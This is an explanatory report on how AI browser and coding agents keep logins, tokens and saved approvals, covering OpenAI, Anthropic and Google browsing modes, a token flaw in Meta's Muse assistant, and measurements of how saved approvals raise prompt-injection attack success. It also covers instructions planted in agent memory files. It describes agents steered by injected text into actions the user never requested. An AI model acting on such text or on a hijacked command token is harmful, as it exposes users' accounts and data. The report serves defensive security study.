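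In July 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* said that the company's new remote browser could not sign in to websites and would stop if a task required it. The later version says users can sign in and stay signed in for future tasks until the login expires. Running an agent on a separate computer still protects the user's own files and browser, but the agent can now work in the user's logged-in accounts.

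OpenAI also discontinued Atlas, a browser that let users choose between logged-in and logged-out browsing. In logged-out mode, the agent did not use existing cookies, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reported that the company would close Atlas on 9 August and move its agent browsing into the ChatGPT desktop app.

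### Four designs and the current defaults

| Browser for the agent | What a steered agent can reach | How long its logins last |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own profile | Every site where the user is logged in | As long as the user's own logins |
| A saved agent profile | Every site the user has logged in to there | Across tasks, until they expire or someone clears them |
| A fresh context for each task | Sites the user logs in to for that task | Until the task ends |
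| Logged-out browsing | Public pages | No logins |

Suppose Carla is logged in to 20 sites in her own browser profile and three in a saved agent profile. Her agent now needs one of those three sites for a ten-minute task. If an attacker steers the agent, 20 logins are exposed if it is running in her own profile, three if it is running in the saved profile, and one if it is running in a fresh context. The saved profile will expose more logins as she uses the agent on other sites, because each new login stays there after the task ends.

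The comparison changes if an attacker breaches the host. Carla's cookies are already on her computer, so letting the agent use her own profile adds no new copy, while saving a profile in a vendor's cloud does. Her three logins there remain usable even when she isn't running a task, and an intruder at the vendor may be able to take them along with other customers' logins.

A fresh browser context would have stopped Hossen's first attack if the user had not logged in to the service. The user wanted only a summary of a page on another site, which didn't require a login, so the approval page would have asked the agent to log in. A fresh context would not have stopped the webhook attack, because that task required access to the account's settings. Closing the context also doesn't cancel a cookie that an attacker has already copied.

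OpenAI and Anthropic both now offer a saved agent profile and access to the user's own browser. OpenAI's cloud browser and the browser built into its desktop app each have their own cookies, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Users can clear the stored logins in the settings. For tasks that need existing logins, OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes an add-on that works in the user's own Chrome profile. By default, the user must approve each new website before the add-on uses it, and can choose to always allow a site.

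Anthropic's desktop agent, Cowork, uses a separate built-in browser by default unless the user already has the company's Chrome extension. According to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, this browser remembers logins across sessions and offers to import cookies from the user's own browser. Importing is optional, but every site on the import list is selected by default, including banks and email. A user who accepts the whole list gives the built-in browser much of the same account access as their own browser. Anthropic strongly advises against using either the built-in browser or the Chrome extension for financial accounts or other people's personal data.

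Google's usual arrangement has the widest reach. The agent can use every site where the user is signed in, according to *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Google's Spark agent can also work in a remote browser, which stops at a login page until the user takes over.

These products have safeguards that Hossen's agents lacked. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* requires the user's explicit permission in every mode for "granting authorizations," which is what Hossen's agents did. But the guide also describes a mode in which Claude never pauses to ask, and it does not explain how the two statements fit together. OpenAI's cloud browser should ask before actions that create an account commitment or are hard to reverse, and Google's agent is meant to ask before submitting web forms.

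Google also tries to limit an agent to origins relevant to its task. According to Parker, a separate function with no access to web content determines which sites the agent may read and which it may also act on. The first version tracked only the sites the agent may act on. These limits would probably have stopped an agent from visiting an approval page when the user wanted a summary. It is less clear whether they would have stopped the webhook attack, in which the agent was on the right site but entered the wrong address.

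Results for a complete product may be far better than Hossen's. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* reports that attacks succeeded less than 0.08 percent of the time in internal tests of Claude Opus 4.8 with the company's other safeguards. The attacks and models differ from Hossen's, so comparing the two figures does not show how much each safeguard contributes. At a rate of 0.08 percent, eight in 10,000 attempts would still succeed, and one success may be enough to create a lasting permission grant.

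### Binding a login to one device

Device-bound session credentials limit the damage from stolen cookies. They work much like the sender-bound tokens described earlier, and a security chip in the user's computer holds the private key. The site issues only short-lived cookies, and the browser needs the key to get new ones, so a thief who copies a cookie to another computer can use it only until it expires.

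In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026), Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger say that software alone cannot reliably stop malware from copying cookies, because the malware can read the same files and memory as the browser. They report a significant reduction in theft for sessions protected by Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) but give no figure. Google made DBSC publicly available in Chrome on Windows in April 2026, with macOS to follow. In May, Google announced in *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) that DBSC was on by default for Google Workspace users on Windows. Other websites have to add support themselves.

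Like bound tokens, device-bound cookies don't stop an attacker who steers the agent, because Carla's own browser renews them. W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials*, states that the method does not prevent temporary access by an attacker present on the user's device. The method also doesn't affect an application the agent has approved, because that application uses its own tokens from its own server.

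Device binding may make some agent products less convenient. If Carla imports a protected cookie into an agent's separate browser, the cookie will presumably stop working once it expires, because that browser cannot renew it. She would then have to log in again there, which would be a minor inconvenience but would remove the main reason for importing cookies.

### The case for staying logged in

Keeping an agent logged in mainly saves the user time and attention. OpenAI's cloud browser can continue a task after the user closes the computer, but it has to wait if a website asks for a password or a security code. Starting each task in a fresh browser context would cause that interruption every time. Frequent login requests might also make users careless about where they enter passwords, which would help an attacker who directs the agent to a fake login page. OpenAI uses a separate model to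 check login requests for signs of phishing, so it evidently considers this a risk.

Staying logged in saves time mainly on the few sites that an agent uses often. If a login takes 30 seconds and Carla's agent uses her customer database five times a day, staying logged in saves her about ten hours over 250 working days. For a site the agent uses once a month, it saves six minutes a year. That is too little to justify leaving the account open to every task in between, especially if the account can move money or reset other passwords.

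A saved profile with a few frequently used sites is a reasonable trade-off, as long as the user logs in separately for anything sensitive. Services could also require a fresh login before approving a new application or webhook. People rarely approve these, so the extra step would be a small inconvenience, and it would make an agent stop before it could turn a short session into lasting access. The login page would have to show clearly who is asking for access and to which account, since the agent's explanation may come from the attacker.

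## The token that controlled Meta's Muse assistant

Muse, a personal assistant that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026, works in its user's email and other accounts without having access to the passwords or tokens that open them. Less than two weeks later, a security researcher showed that malware on a user's Mac could take control of Muse without those credentials, by capturing the token that the user's own app uses to send commands to Muse.

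### How Muse keeps credentials away from the agent

According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), every user gets a separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with its own browser. Muse can send email, book travel, fill in forms and buy things, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. The user chooses which services to connect and what Muse may do in each, such as only reading mail or also sending it. The credentials for those services stay on the machine between requests, so Muse retains access by design.

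*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Meta designed the system assuming that someone may be attacking the agent through the data it reads. Meta therefore keeps the agent, its files and the programs it runs in a container called the runtime cell. Full administrator rights inside the cell do not carry over to the rest of the machine, where the security services run. These services include models that check text going to and from the main model for prompt injection, and Sentinel, a program that controls the agent's dealings with the outside world and that the agent cannot override. *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) notes that the credential store is also outside the cell.

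Suppose Carla, the sales manager from the earlier examples, uses Muse to find an unpaid invoice in her mail.

1. She connects her mail account, and the credential goes into the store.
2. She asks for the invoice. The agent prepares a call to the mail service without having the real credential.
3. Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorizes the call, according to SiliconANGLE. Where necessary, it asks Carla for permission.
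4. Sentinel inserts the real token as the call leaves the machine.
5. The mail service returns the messages, and the agent reads them.

Even if injected text in one of those messages persuades the agent to reveal everything it knows, the agent can't reveal a mail token because it doesn't have one. Anthropic's vault and proxy, described earlier, protect credentials similarly. In an agent environment Microsoft describes, a separate service issues a short-lived token for each tool call, which Microsoft says helps make credential theft "structurally impossible".

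OpenClaw's documentation describes a similar feature more carefully. The agent gets an encrypted stand-in for the credential, which is useless to a thief on its own, but the documentation warns that this does not protect other private context. For example, after step five the agent has the text of Carla's messages, so a thief who wants them may not need the token.

The design also depends on the isolation of each virtual machine, which Meta advertised at launch. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported in October that, before releasing Muse to the public, Meta had fixed a flaw that could have let a user escape the virtual machine and reach sensitive internal Meta databases. The flaw shows that a breach of the host is a realistic danger even when every user has a separate machine.

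### What Wardle demonstrated

On 17 September Meta released a Mac version of Muse. With the user's permission, it can use local files, Messages, Notes and Calendar, and it keeps running after the user closes its window. On 21 September Patrick Wardle, who founded the Objective-See Foundation and previously worked at NASA and the US National Security Agency, disclosed a flaw in the app.

Malware already running under the user's account could exploit a hidden setting to capture the token that controls Muse, without any special macOS permissions. Wardle used a compromised Muse session to locate a linked iPhone in Barcelona and make it scan for nearby Bluetooth devices. Arntz (2026) warned in *Meta's Muse AI assistant has a zero-day* that an attacker could also control the user's connected accounts.

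Meta removed the setting from the released app within a day, and Wardle confirmed the fix on 22 September. If the flaw was there from the first Mac release, it was exploitable for four or five days. The number of people exposed is uncertain. Muse passed 2.5 million downloads in its first 13 days, but the Mac app was available only at the end of that period. Columbus describes Wardle's demonstration but reports no theft from an actual user.

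David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs called the flaw a local privilege escalation, not a remote exploit. A local privilege escalation lets someone who can already run code on a computer do more than that code should be able to do. He is right about how an attack has to start, and The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026) also reports that the flaw cannot break into a Mac on its own. Wardle replied that a remote attacker could get the initial access by tricking the user into running a single command. Criminals already use this trick, known as ClickFix, and it doesn't require the victim to download or install anything.

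Malware on a Mac is a serious problem even without Muse, since it can already read many of the user's files and perhaps copy browser cookies. But macOS normally asks the user before a program can read the calendar or find the computer's location, and malware without those permissions is limited. Muse had permissions of its own, and *Meta Muse Flaw Exposed Mac Users* (Gonzales, 2026) describes the danger as the abuse of permissions users had already granted. The phone in Wardle's demonstration was also a separate device from the Mac. Calling the attack "local" is therefore misleading about its reach, although it fairly describes how the attacker gets in.

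### Stealing a credential and commanding its holder

Suppose Carla has connected Muse to her mail, her phone and the files on her Mac, and has given it permission to read all three. Her Mac stays on all morning.

In one version of events, a thief copies Carla's mail credential at 10:00. At 10:30 she notices something odd in her mailbox and revokes the credential. The mail service then rejects the copy, so the thief has had access to one account for half an hour.

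In the other version, the thief copies the token that commands Muse. Carla again notices something odd in her mailbox at 10:30 and revokes the mail credential. Muse can no longer read her mail, so the thief can't either. At 10:40 she reconnects the account because she needs Muse to finish a job. The thief can't read her new credential in the store but can order Muse to use it. If Meta cancels the Muse token at noon, the thief has had access to the mail for an hour and 50 minutes, and to the files and phone for two hours each. The total is five hours and 50 minutes, almost 12 times as much as in the first version.

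| | Mail credential | Token that commands Muse |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief can reach | The mailbox, within the credential's limits | Mail, files and phone, within the limits on Muse |
| Where requests to the mail service come from | The thief's computer | Carla's machine in Meta's cloud |
| Effect of Muse's credential store | Keeps the credential from a steered agent | None, because Sentinel supplies the credential |
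| Effect of replacing the mail credential | Ends the theft | Interrupts it until Carla reconnects her mail |
| What ends all of the thief's access | Revoking the mail credential | Cancelling the Muse token |

In both versions, the credential store keeps the mail credential secret from the agent and from anyone who controls the agent. That secrecy hardly matters in the second version, because the agent still acts for whoever commands it. The mail service receives a valid credential from the machine that normally presents it, so neither an address restriction nor a key-bound token would help.

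Muse's checks for prompt injection are also unlikely to catch a thief who has the command token. The thief doesn't have to hide an instruction in an email, because commands sent with the token arrive as if Carla had typed them. They can also be worded exactly as hers would be, such as "Find last month's invoices."

If the token works from another computer, as a copied cookie does, removing the malware from Carla's Mac will not end the theft.

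### What Sentinel can still prevent

A thief who commands Muse cannot automatically do everything. Meta says that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. If Carla's phone asks her to approve a payment she never requested, she can refuse it and will know that something is wrong. The service that Muse uses at checkout also issues a single-use card number, so the thief would not learn her real card details.

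That protection depends on who gets the request. If Sentinel sends it to a device the thief doesn't control and requires Carla's fingerprint, the thief can't approve it. If the request appears in the conversation that the stolen token opens, the thief may be able to approve it. Meta promises in its launch post that Muse will ask the person, but does not explain how Muse confirms that the answer comes from that person. Carla can also change Muse's access whenever she likes, and a thief with her level of control might be able to widen it.

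Approvals also offer little protection when Carla has allowed an action in advance. If a policy already lets Muse read her mail, Sentinel has no reason to ask her when the thief wants to read it. The thief also doesn't need to send the messages to an unfamiliar web address, because Muse can presumably report them in its reply. Read-only access is safer than permission to send, but it still exposes any invoices, contracts and links for resetting other passwords in the mailbox.

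There is little public evidence of how far a thief could get before Sentinel intervened. Wardle got the phone's location and started the Bluetooth scan, but Columbus does not say whether either action led to an approval request. In a separate test, VentureBeat connected Muse to a Google spreadsheet and asked it to add a row, which took nine seconds. Columbus does not mention an approval in that test either, and nine seconds leaves little time for one. But the action was harmless and the tester had requested it, so the test does not show how Sentinel would treat an unusual payment.

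Time limits on permissions could further restrict what the thief can access. Suppose Carla needs Muse to read her mail twice a day, for 15 minutes each time. If the permission expires after each use, Muse can access her mail for 30 minutes a day, or about 2 percent of the time, instead of all day. A thief who has the token for only a few minutes will probably be unable to read her mail. A thief who keeps it for a whole day can wait until Muse next has permission, and one who can approve a renewal doesn't have to wait.

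Meta's launch post describes choosing levels of access and disconnecting services, but it does not mention permissions that lapse on their own. Such permissions would conflict with one of the product's main attractions. An agent selling Carla's car may have to watch her mailbox for three weeks in case a buyer replies, and a 15-minute permission would make that impossible. A three-week permission limited to messages about the sale would suit that job better, because a thief could read those messages but not the rest of her mail.

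### After the September fix

Removing the hidden setting stopped further thefts by that route on Macs with the corrected app, but it would not by itself have cancelled a token already copied. It is not publicly known whether Meta also invalidated the tokens issued before the fix. If it did, any thief would have lost control of Muse at that point, and users would probably have had to sign in again.

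A user who suspected a theft could check Muse's audit trail, which lists what the agent has done and plans to do. An employer would have a harder time, because VentureBeat found no administrator's console in Muse and no way to export its records to a company's security systems. An employee might also have given Muse an API key for a company service. That does not create an OAuth grant, so a security team that reviews only grants would miss the key and would need to check the service's own records to find it. After a theft, the company might not know which of its services the thief could have reached.

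Meta said at launch that it would introduce a "Confidential VM" later in 2026, encrypted with a key that only the user holds, so that even Meta cannot read its contents. This should help if someone breaches Meta's systems. It would probably not stop a thief with the command token, because Muse has to be able to read the user's data to carry out their orders.

On 24 November, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, reported that researchers had found another chain of flaws that could let a single malicious web page expose users' private chats. The page might have made Muse reveal the chats during one visit, in which case the attacker's access would have ended with the session. Or it might have captured a login or token that kept working afterwards, as in Wardle's case, which would have given the attacker lasting access. The reported outcome does not establish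 which. Either way, the attacker could read old conversations only because they were still available after the requests that produced them had ended.

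## Approvals that coding agents carry into later tasks

Many coding agents normally ask before running a command or changing a file but, like Muse, do not ask again if the user has already allowed the action. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang and colleagues measured how much these saved approvals help an attacker who influences a later task.

A saved approval helps an attacker who can already steer the agent or change the files it works with, because the developer no longer sees a prompt where they could refuse. Someone who only copies the approval gains nothing, because it doesn't give access to an account.

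### What the agents store

Zhang and colleagues read the source code of eight coding agents and checked their findings by running each agent's approval code. In four of them (OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Goose and OpenCode), a saved approval carries over into later tasks, but the stored rule includes only part of what the user saw when approving.

| Agent | What the rule records | What one approval then allows |
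|---|---|---|
| Goose | The tool's name | After one shell command, every shell command |
| Gemini CLI | The command root, which is the program's name | After changing one file's permissions with `chmod`, any use of `chmod` |
| Codex | A command prefix, which is the command's opening words | After `python3 runner.py`, the same words with any further options |
| OpenCode | The exact command | The same command again |

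All four rules remain after the session ends. OpenCode's applies only in the project where the user created it, while Codex's applies in all of the user's projects. The other four agents create no such rule. Cline and Continue rely on general settings, an approval in OpenHands lasts for one conversation, and Aider stores only refusals.

A command prefix can be broader than it looks. One of the Codex rules in the study is the single word `python3`, which covers every Python program. Codex sometimes suggests a prefix itself, and OpenAI's *Rules* advises users to review it carefully before accepting. According to the same page, an allowed command runs outside Codex's sandbox, so one click removes both the prompt and the sandbox. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this with a harmless file that the sandbox had blocked Codex from writing. However, when an agent chains several simple commands together,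 Codex checks each one separately, so a rule that allows one does not allow the others.

Goose's permission rules are too coarse to implement its own advice. Its *Managing Tool Permissions* recommends asking before system commands, and its sample configuration always allows test runs. Both presumably go through the shell tool, and a permission that covers the whole tool cannot always allow test runs while requiring approval for system commands.

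These products change quickly. In OpenCode's earlier documentation, an "always" approval lasts only for the current session. In its newer documentation, approvals stay with the project and may cover a prefix, so allowing `git status --short` could also allow `git status` with other options. That is broader than the exact match in the study. Claude Code was not among the eight agents. Anthropic says Claude Code's saved command approvals apply to later sessions in the same code repository, while permission to edit files ends with the session.

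A developer who suspects that someone has steered the agent has to find the stored rules and remove them.

### One command with two effects

Suppose Dana, a developer, has a short script called `count.py` that prints the number of files in her project. On Monday her agent asks to run `python3 count.py`. She reads the script, sees that it is harmless, and chooses to always allow the command.

On Thursday Dana downloads a colleague's update, which changes the script so that it creates an empty file as well as counting files. The agent runs `python3 count.py` again. The command matches the rule exactly, so the agent doesn't ask for approval, and the empty file appears. The file is harmless, but the changed script could have done anything that Dana's account can do. Even the narrowest rule in the table would have let it run, because the command is the same.

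Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test in Goose with an altered script that created a harmless marker file. Without a saved approval, Goose prompted for approval before running the script, the experimenters refused, and no marker appeared. With an approval saved during an earlier ordinary run, Goose ran the script without prompting, and the marker appeared. The result was the same in all five repetitions.

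A new prompt on Thursday might not have helped Dana much, because it would have shown the same `python3 count.py` as on Monday. She would have had to open the script again to notice the change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found 31 in which an uninformative approval prompt contributed to the problem. Such prompts show the command but not what it will do to the user's files.

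### How quickly approvals accumulate

Zhang and colleagues measured how fast saved approvals build up during ordinary jobs from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They took other tasks' actions that would have required approval at the start and calculated what share of them would now run without a new approval.

In Goose the share reached 1.00 after a single task. In Gemini CLI it was 0.12 after one task, 0.44 after two and 0.84 after 64. After 64 tasks it was only 0.12 in Codex and 0.11 in OpenCode. Codex and OpenCode had nearly equal shares even though one matches a prefix and the other the exact command, so exposure depends on how often later tasks repeat the same commands as well as on the type of rule.

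By the same figures, if a new task would produce 100 prompts, Codex's accumulated rules would remove about 12 and Gemini CLI's about 84. A developer who works in one project for months probably repeats commands far more often than the unrelated test tasks do. If so, Codex's rules would remove more prompts for that developer and also increase the exposure.

### From a saved approval to a successful attack

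For an attack to succeed, the model must attempt the harmful action, the action must run without an approval prompt, and it must have the effect the attacker wanted. Zhang and colleagues measured these stages separately in AgentDojo, a test suite that simulates banking, travel, chat and office work. They used 508 cases in which injected text asked for something outside the user's task. Before each attack, the simulated agent had saved approvals from 0 to 64 ordinary tasks, which the researchers selected without considering whether the approvals would help the attack. As in Goose, each approval covered every later use of the same tool.

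Multiplying the three rates gives the attack success rate. These are the results for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025:

| Earlier tasks | Harmful action attempted | Attempts that ran unasked | Unasked actions that had the intended effect | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 | 0.000 | – | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.393 | 0.173 | 0.780 | 0.053 |
| 8 | 0.399 | 0.670 | 0.655 | 0.175 |
| 64 | 0.408 | 0.995 | 0.687 | 0.279 |

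After 64 tasks, the model tried the harmful action in about 207 of 508 cases (40.8%). Nearly all of those attempts (99.5%) ran without asking the user for approval, and 68.7% of those that ran achieved the attacker's aim. The attack therefore succeeded in roughly 142 cases, or 27.9% of the total (0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687 = 0.279).

GPT-4.1's rate of attempting harmful actions rose by only four percentage points over the whole range, while the share of those attempts that ran without asking the user went from zero to almost all. The small rise makes sense because the agent's software stores the approvals and doesn't show the list to the model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made fewer attempts as approvals accumulated, falling from 90 percent of cases at the start to 48 percent after 64 tasks. Its attack success rate still rose the most, from zero to 35.1 percent. After 64 tasks, the success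 rate was 23.7 percent for Qwen3-14B and 11.4 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

No attack achieved its aim against Claude Sonnet 5, and at most 0.4 percent did against Llama 3.3 70B. Claude attempted the harmful action in one of the 508 cases, whatever the number of earlier tasks. Once the agent had approvals from 16 or more tasks, that action ran without a request for approval, though it did not achieve the attacker's aim. The approval rules were therefore no stricter for Claude, and the attacks failed almost entirely because the model did not follow the injected text. All the attacks used the same template, so an attacker who adapted the text to Claude might do better.

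Two features of the experiment probably make the effect look larger than it would be in practice. First, it applied approval rules reconstructed from the coding agents' code to AgentDojo's simulated tools, rather than running the agents themselves. Second, AgentDojo is small, with 97 ordinary tasks according to *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), so the approvals from 64 tasks probably cover much of what an agent can do there. An agent with many more tools would take longer to reach that coverage.

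### Narrower rules and approvals for one task

Zhang and colleagues then reused the 64 earlier tasks but changed how broadly each approval applied. Suppose a user has let an agent email Bob at a supplier. A rule for the whole tool lets the agent email anyone, a rule for the scope lets it email anyone at the supplier's domain, and an exact rule lets it email only Bob. The researchers also tested two systems that decide what to allow based on the user's current task, and a policy that carried over no approvals. The table shows the attack success rates for the four models with a clear effect.

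| Model | Same tool | Same scope | Exact target | Progent | PAuth | No reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 35.1% | 11.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.9% | 8.8% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.7% | 9.6% | 3.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |

Narrower matching accounts for most of the reduction, and developers can add it without giving up saved approvals. Some attacks still succeed with exact matching because the rule stores the target but not the reason for the approval. For example, a user who lets the agent send Bob a lunch invitation also allows it to send Bob a confidential contract later.

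*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a list of rules. A language model writes the first rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program uses logic instead of a language model to work out whether each change would allow anything new. The software automatically applies changes that only remove permissions, but changes that add permissions need approval.

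For example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the agent is allowed only to search for that email. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary on Slack, so Progent asks for approval to add those tools. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, Progent restricts messages to that name without asking for approval. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, following it would require another new permission, which the approver can refuse.

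In their own tests, Shi and colleagues reduced attack success in AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and only 6 percent of rule changes needed approval. Zhang and colleagues used only the rules that Progent writes at the start of a task. They also counted successful attacks but not the legitimate work each policy would have blocked, so their comparison cannot establish which policy is best overall.

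*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PAuth, which authorizes an agent to make only the calls that the user's task requires. In its example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their balance at Citi from an account at Chase. Chase's server works out from the request which payment to expect, and Citi supplies a signed record of the balance. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. A payment of $101, or one to anyone else, triggers a question to the user. No permission remains once the task is complete. In the researchers' own tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 calls that departed from them.

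The zeros in the table are weaker evidence for PAuth than they seem. Zhang and colleagues tested only its rule that approvals do not pass from one task to the next, not its checks on where values come from. Every attack asked for something outside the current task, so this rule was bound to block them all.

Zhang and colleagues object that PAuth gives up reuse, which is the purpose of saved approvals. Sharma and colleagues would answer that users don't need saved approvals if typing the request already authorizes every step. That works for a payment, where the request determines the amount and recipient, but it is harder to apply to a coding request such as "fix the failing test", which doesn't determine the commands the agent will need. Sharma and colleagues assume that the task is unambiguous, that the user has reviewed it carefully, and that each service can run a language model to interpret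 it.

### Tests on three real agents

Zhang and colleagues ran the live test on the approval systems built into Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose. In each of 55 cases, the command stayed the same while something it depended on changed, as in Dana's example. They ran every case five times with no saved approvals and five times with approvals saved from earlier legitimate work. They counted an attack as successful if the command produced an unwanted but harmless effect without a new approval prompt.

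Saved approvals raised attack success by an average of 24.9 percentage points across the three agents. Goose, which had the broadest rules, was affected by four of the five kinds of change. Gemini CLI was affected by three, while Codex showed only limited increases. Codex and Goose ran on the same model, so comparing them gives fairly good evidence that the rules matter. Gemini CLI used a different model, which may explain part of its result.

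| What changed | Cases | Effect of saved approvals |
|---|---|---|
| The program that the command starts | 21 | Attack success rose by up to 46 points across this row and the next |
| A library that the program loads | 20 | See above |
| The project's configuration | 10 | An increase only in Goose |
| The contents of a script | 2 | Increases of 30 points in Codex, 60 in Gemini CLI and 90 in Goose |
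| The project folder | 2 | No increase |

The large effect for changed scripts is uncertain because it comes from only two cases, or ten runs per agent under each condition. The finding of no effect for project folders is equally uncertain.

The 24.9-point average also does not estimate the risk in an ordinary project. The researchers kept only the 55 of 133 possible cases in which they had confirmed that the change would have an observable effect. In the archived Goose run they describe in detail, they also chose permanent approval when the product offered it. The live test therefore measures what saved approvals add once an attacker has changed a relevant file, for a user who saves approvals readily.

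### Two flaws in Gemini CLI and Codex

Zhang and colleagues cite security advisories for Gemini CLI and Codex as real instances of the problem. Both concern misplaced trust, but neither describes an attacker reusing an approval a user had saved.

GitHub's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), published in April, rates the two Gemini CLI flaws 10, the maximum severity. When Gemini CLI ran without a user present, it trusted its working folder and loaded settings from it, even if a stranger had supplied the files. In its mode for approving everything, it also ignored detailed limits on commands, so a list that permitted one harmless command permitted every command. Version 0.39.1 fixed both flaws by requiring someone to mark a folder as trusted and by applying the limits in the approve-everything mode too.

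The flaw in Codex was closer to Dana's example. In *CVE-2025-61260*, Mill and Vanunu (2025) found that Codex trusted a project's configuration file because of its location and did not check it again when its contents changed. A file could be harmless when a colleague reviewed it and become malicious later, though Codex never asked the user to approve it. Mill and Vanunu reported the flaw on 7 August 2025, and OpenAI released a fix in version 0.23.0 on 20 August. Mill and Vanunu's tests confirmed that the fix worked, but GitLab's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026) still lists 0.23.0 as affected. Installing a later version avoids this uncertainty.

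Both companies intentionally let ordinary saved approvals apply in later tasks, and neither fix stops this. According to Google's *Policy engine*, Gemini CLI users can choose to allow a tool "for all future sessions".

### What asking every time would cost

Discarding approvals after each task reduced attack success to zero for every model in the controlled test. However, the study counts an attack as stopped whenever an approval prompt appears, which assumes the user would refuse.

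Many users would approve a dangerous command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

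This could remove most of the benefit of asking every time. If users approved 86.4 percent of harmful actions, GPT-4.1's attack success rate with an approval prompt each time would be about 0.408 × 0.864 × 0.687, or 24 percent. With approvals saved from 64 tasks, it was 28 percent. The saved approvals would then add about four percentage points instead of 28. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's testers were not working on their own projects and people may check a payment more carefully than a shell command.

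Saved approvals might even help if users, seeing fewer prompts, considered each one more carefully. Suppose they raise the share of dangerous prompts that Dana refuses from 5 to 17 percent. She is better off only if at least 29 percent of dangerous actions still produce a prompt, since 17 percent of 29 is about 5. Goose's rule for the whole shell would leave her worse off because no shell command would produce a prompt. Codex's rules would leave most prompts in place, but might therefore not reduce her fatigue much. In simulations that assume a certain level of fatigue, *Approve What, Exactly?* similarly finds that having fewer prompts helps only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

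People also save approvals because they are tired of prompts. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The sample is small, but Anthropic's figures also suggest that broad rules are common. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing shell commands, and many of these rules allowed any code in a language such as Python to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) therefore warns against treating repeated approval as proof that the user wants the same decision in future.

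Anthropic's answer is to have software review most actions. Its automatic check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. Anthropic published this result to support making the check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome, but the gap is very large. While the check is on, Claude Code ignores saved rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code. These rules stay saved and apply again when the user switches to another mode. Narrower rules still apply before the check, so if Dana has allowed her project's usual test command, the check may never review it, even after somebody changes the tests.

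Scheduled jobs need some form of saved approval. When nobody is present, Gemini CLI forbids any action that needs approval, so a job without saved approvals stops at the first such action.

Zhang and colleagues suggest storing the relevant context with the approval and asking again when that context changes. In Dana's case, the agent could save a digital fingerprint of `count.py` and compare it before each run. If she runs the script 20 times a day and it changes three times, she gets three prompts instead of 20, and each could show her what has changed. Claude Code already does something similar in one case: it asks again when a command moves to a different folder and runs the version-control program git there, because git may run programs stored in that folder.

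Deciding what to include in the fingerprint is difficult. A fingerprint of `count.py` would miss a change in a library that the script loads, and changed libraries were among the most common cases in the live test. Including every library would catch that, but a routine update can alter hundreds of files, more than Dana could realistically review in a prompt. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much context an approval needs. The PORTICO system avoids part of the problem by withdrawing access when a subtask ends, so permissions last for less time.

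*Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes judging a command by its consequences before they become permanent, using a snapshot of the workspace that the agent can restore. This would catch the extra file in Dana's example, whatever caused it. Emails and payments would still need approval before the agent sends them, because restoring a snapshot cannot undo them.

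## Planted instructions that run in later sessions

A saved approval has no effect until the agent attempts the action it covers. An attacker who steers an agent once can have it write an instruction into a file that it reads in later sessions. That instruction can make the agent attempt harmful actions long afterwards, without further action by the attacker.

A planted instruction is only text and grants no access. An instruction to send new invoices to an outside address, for example, works only in a session where the agent can still read the invoices and send mail. An agent that keeps its logins between requests has that access in every session.

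### How an instruction gets from one session to the next

A memory file holds facts and preferences that an agent saves, and the runtime loads it at the start of every session. A scheduled-task file lists jobs for the agent to do when no user is present. A timer, often called a heartbeat, starts the agent at regular intervals to read the list.

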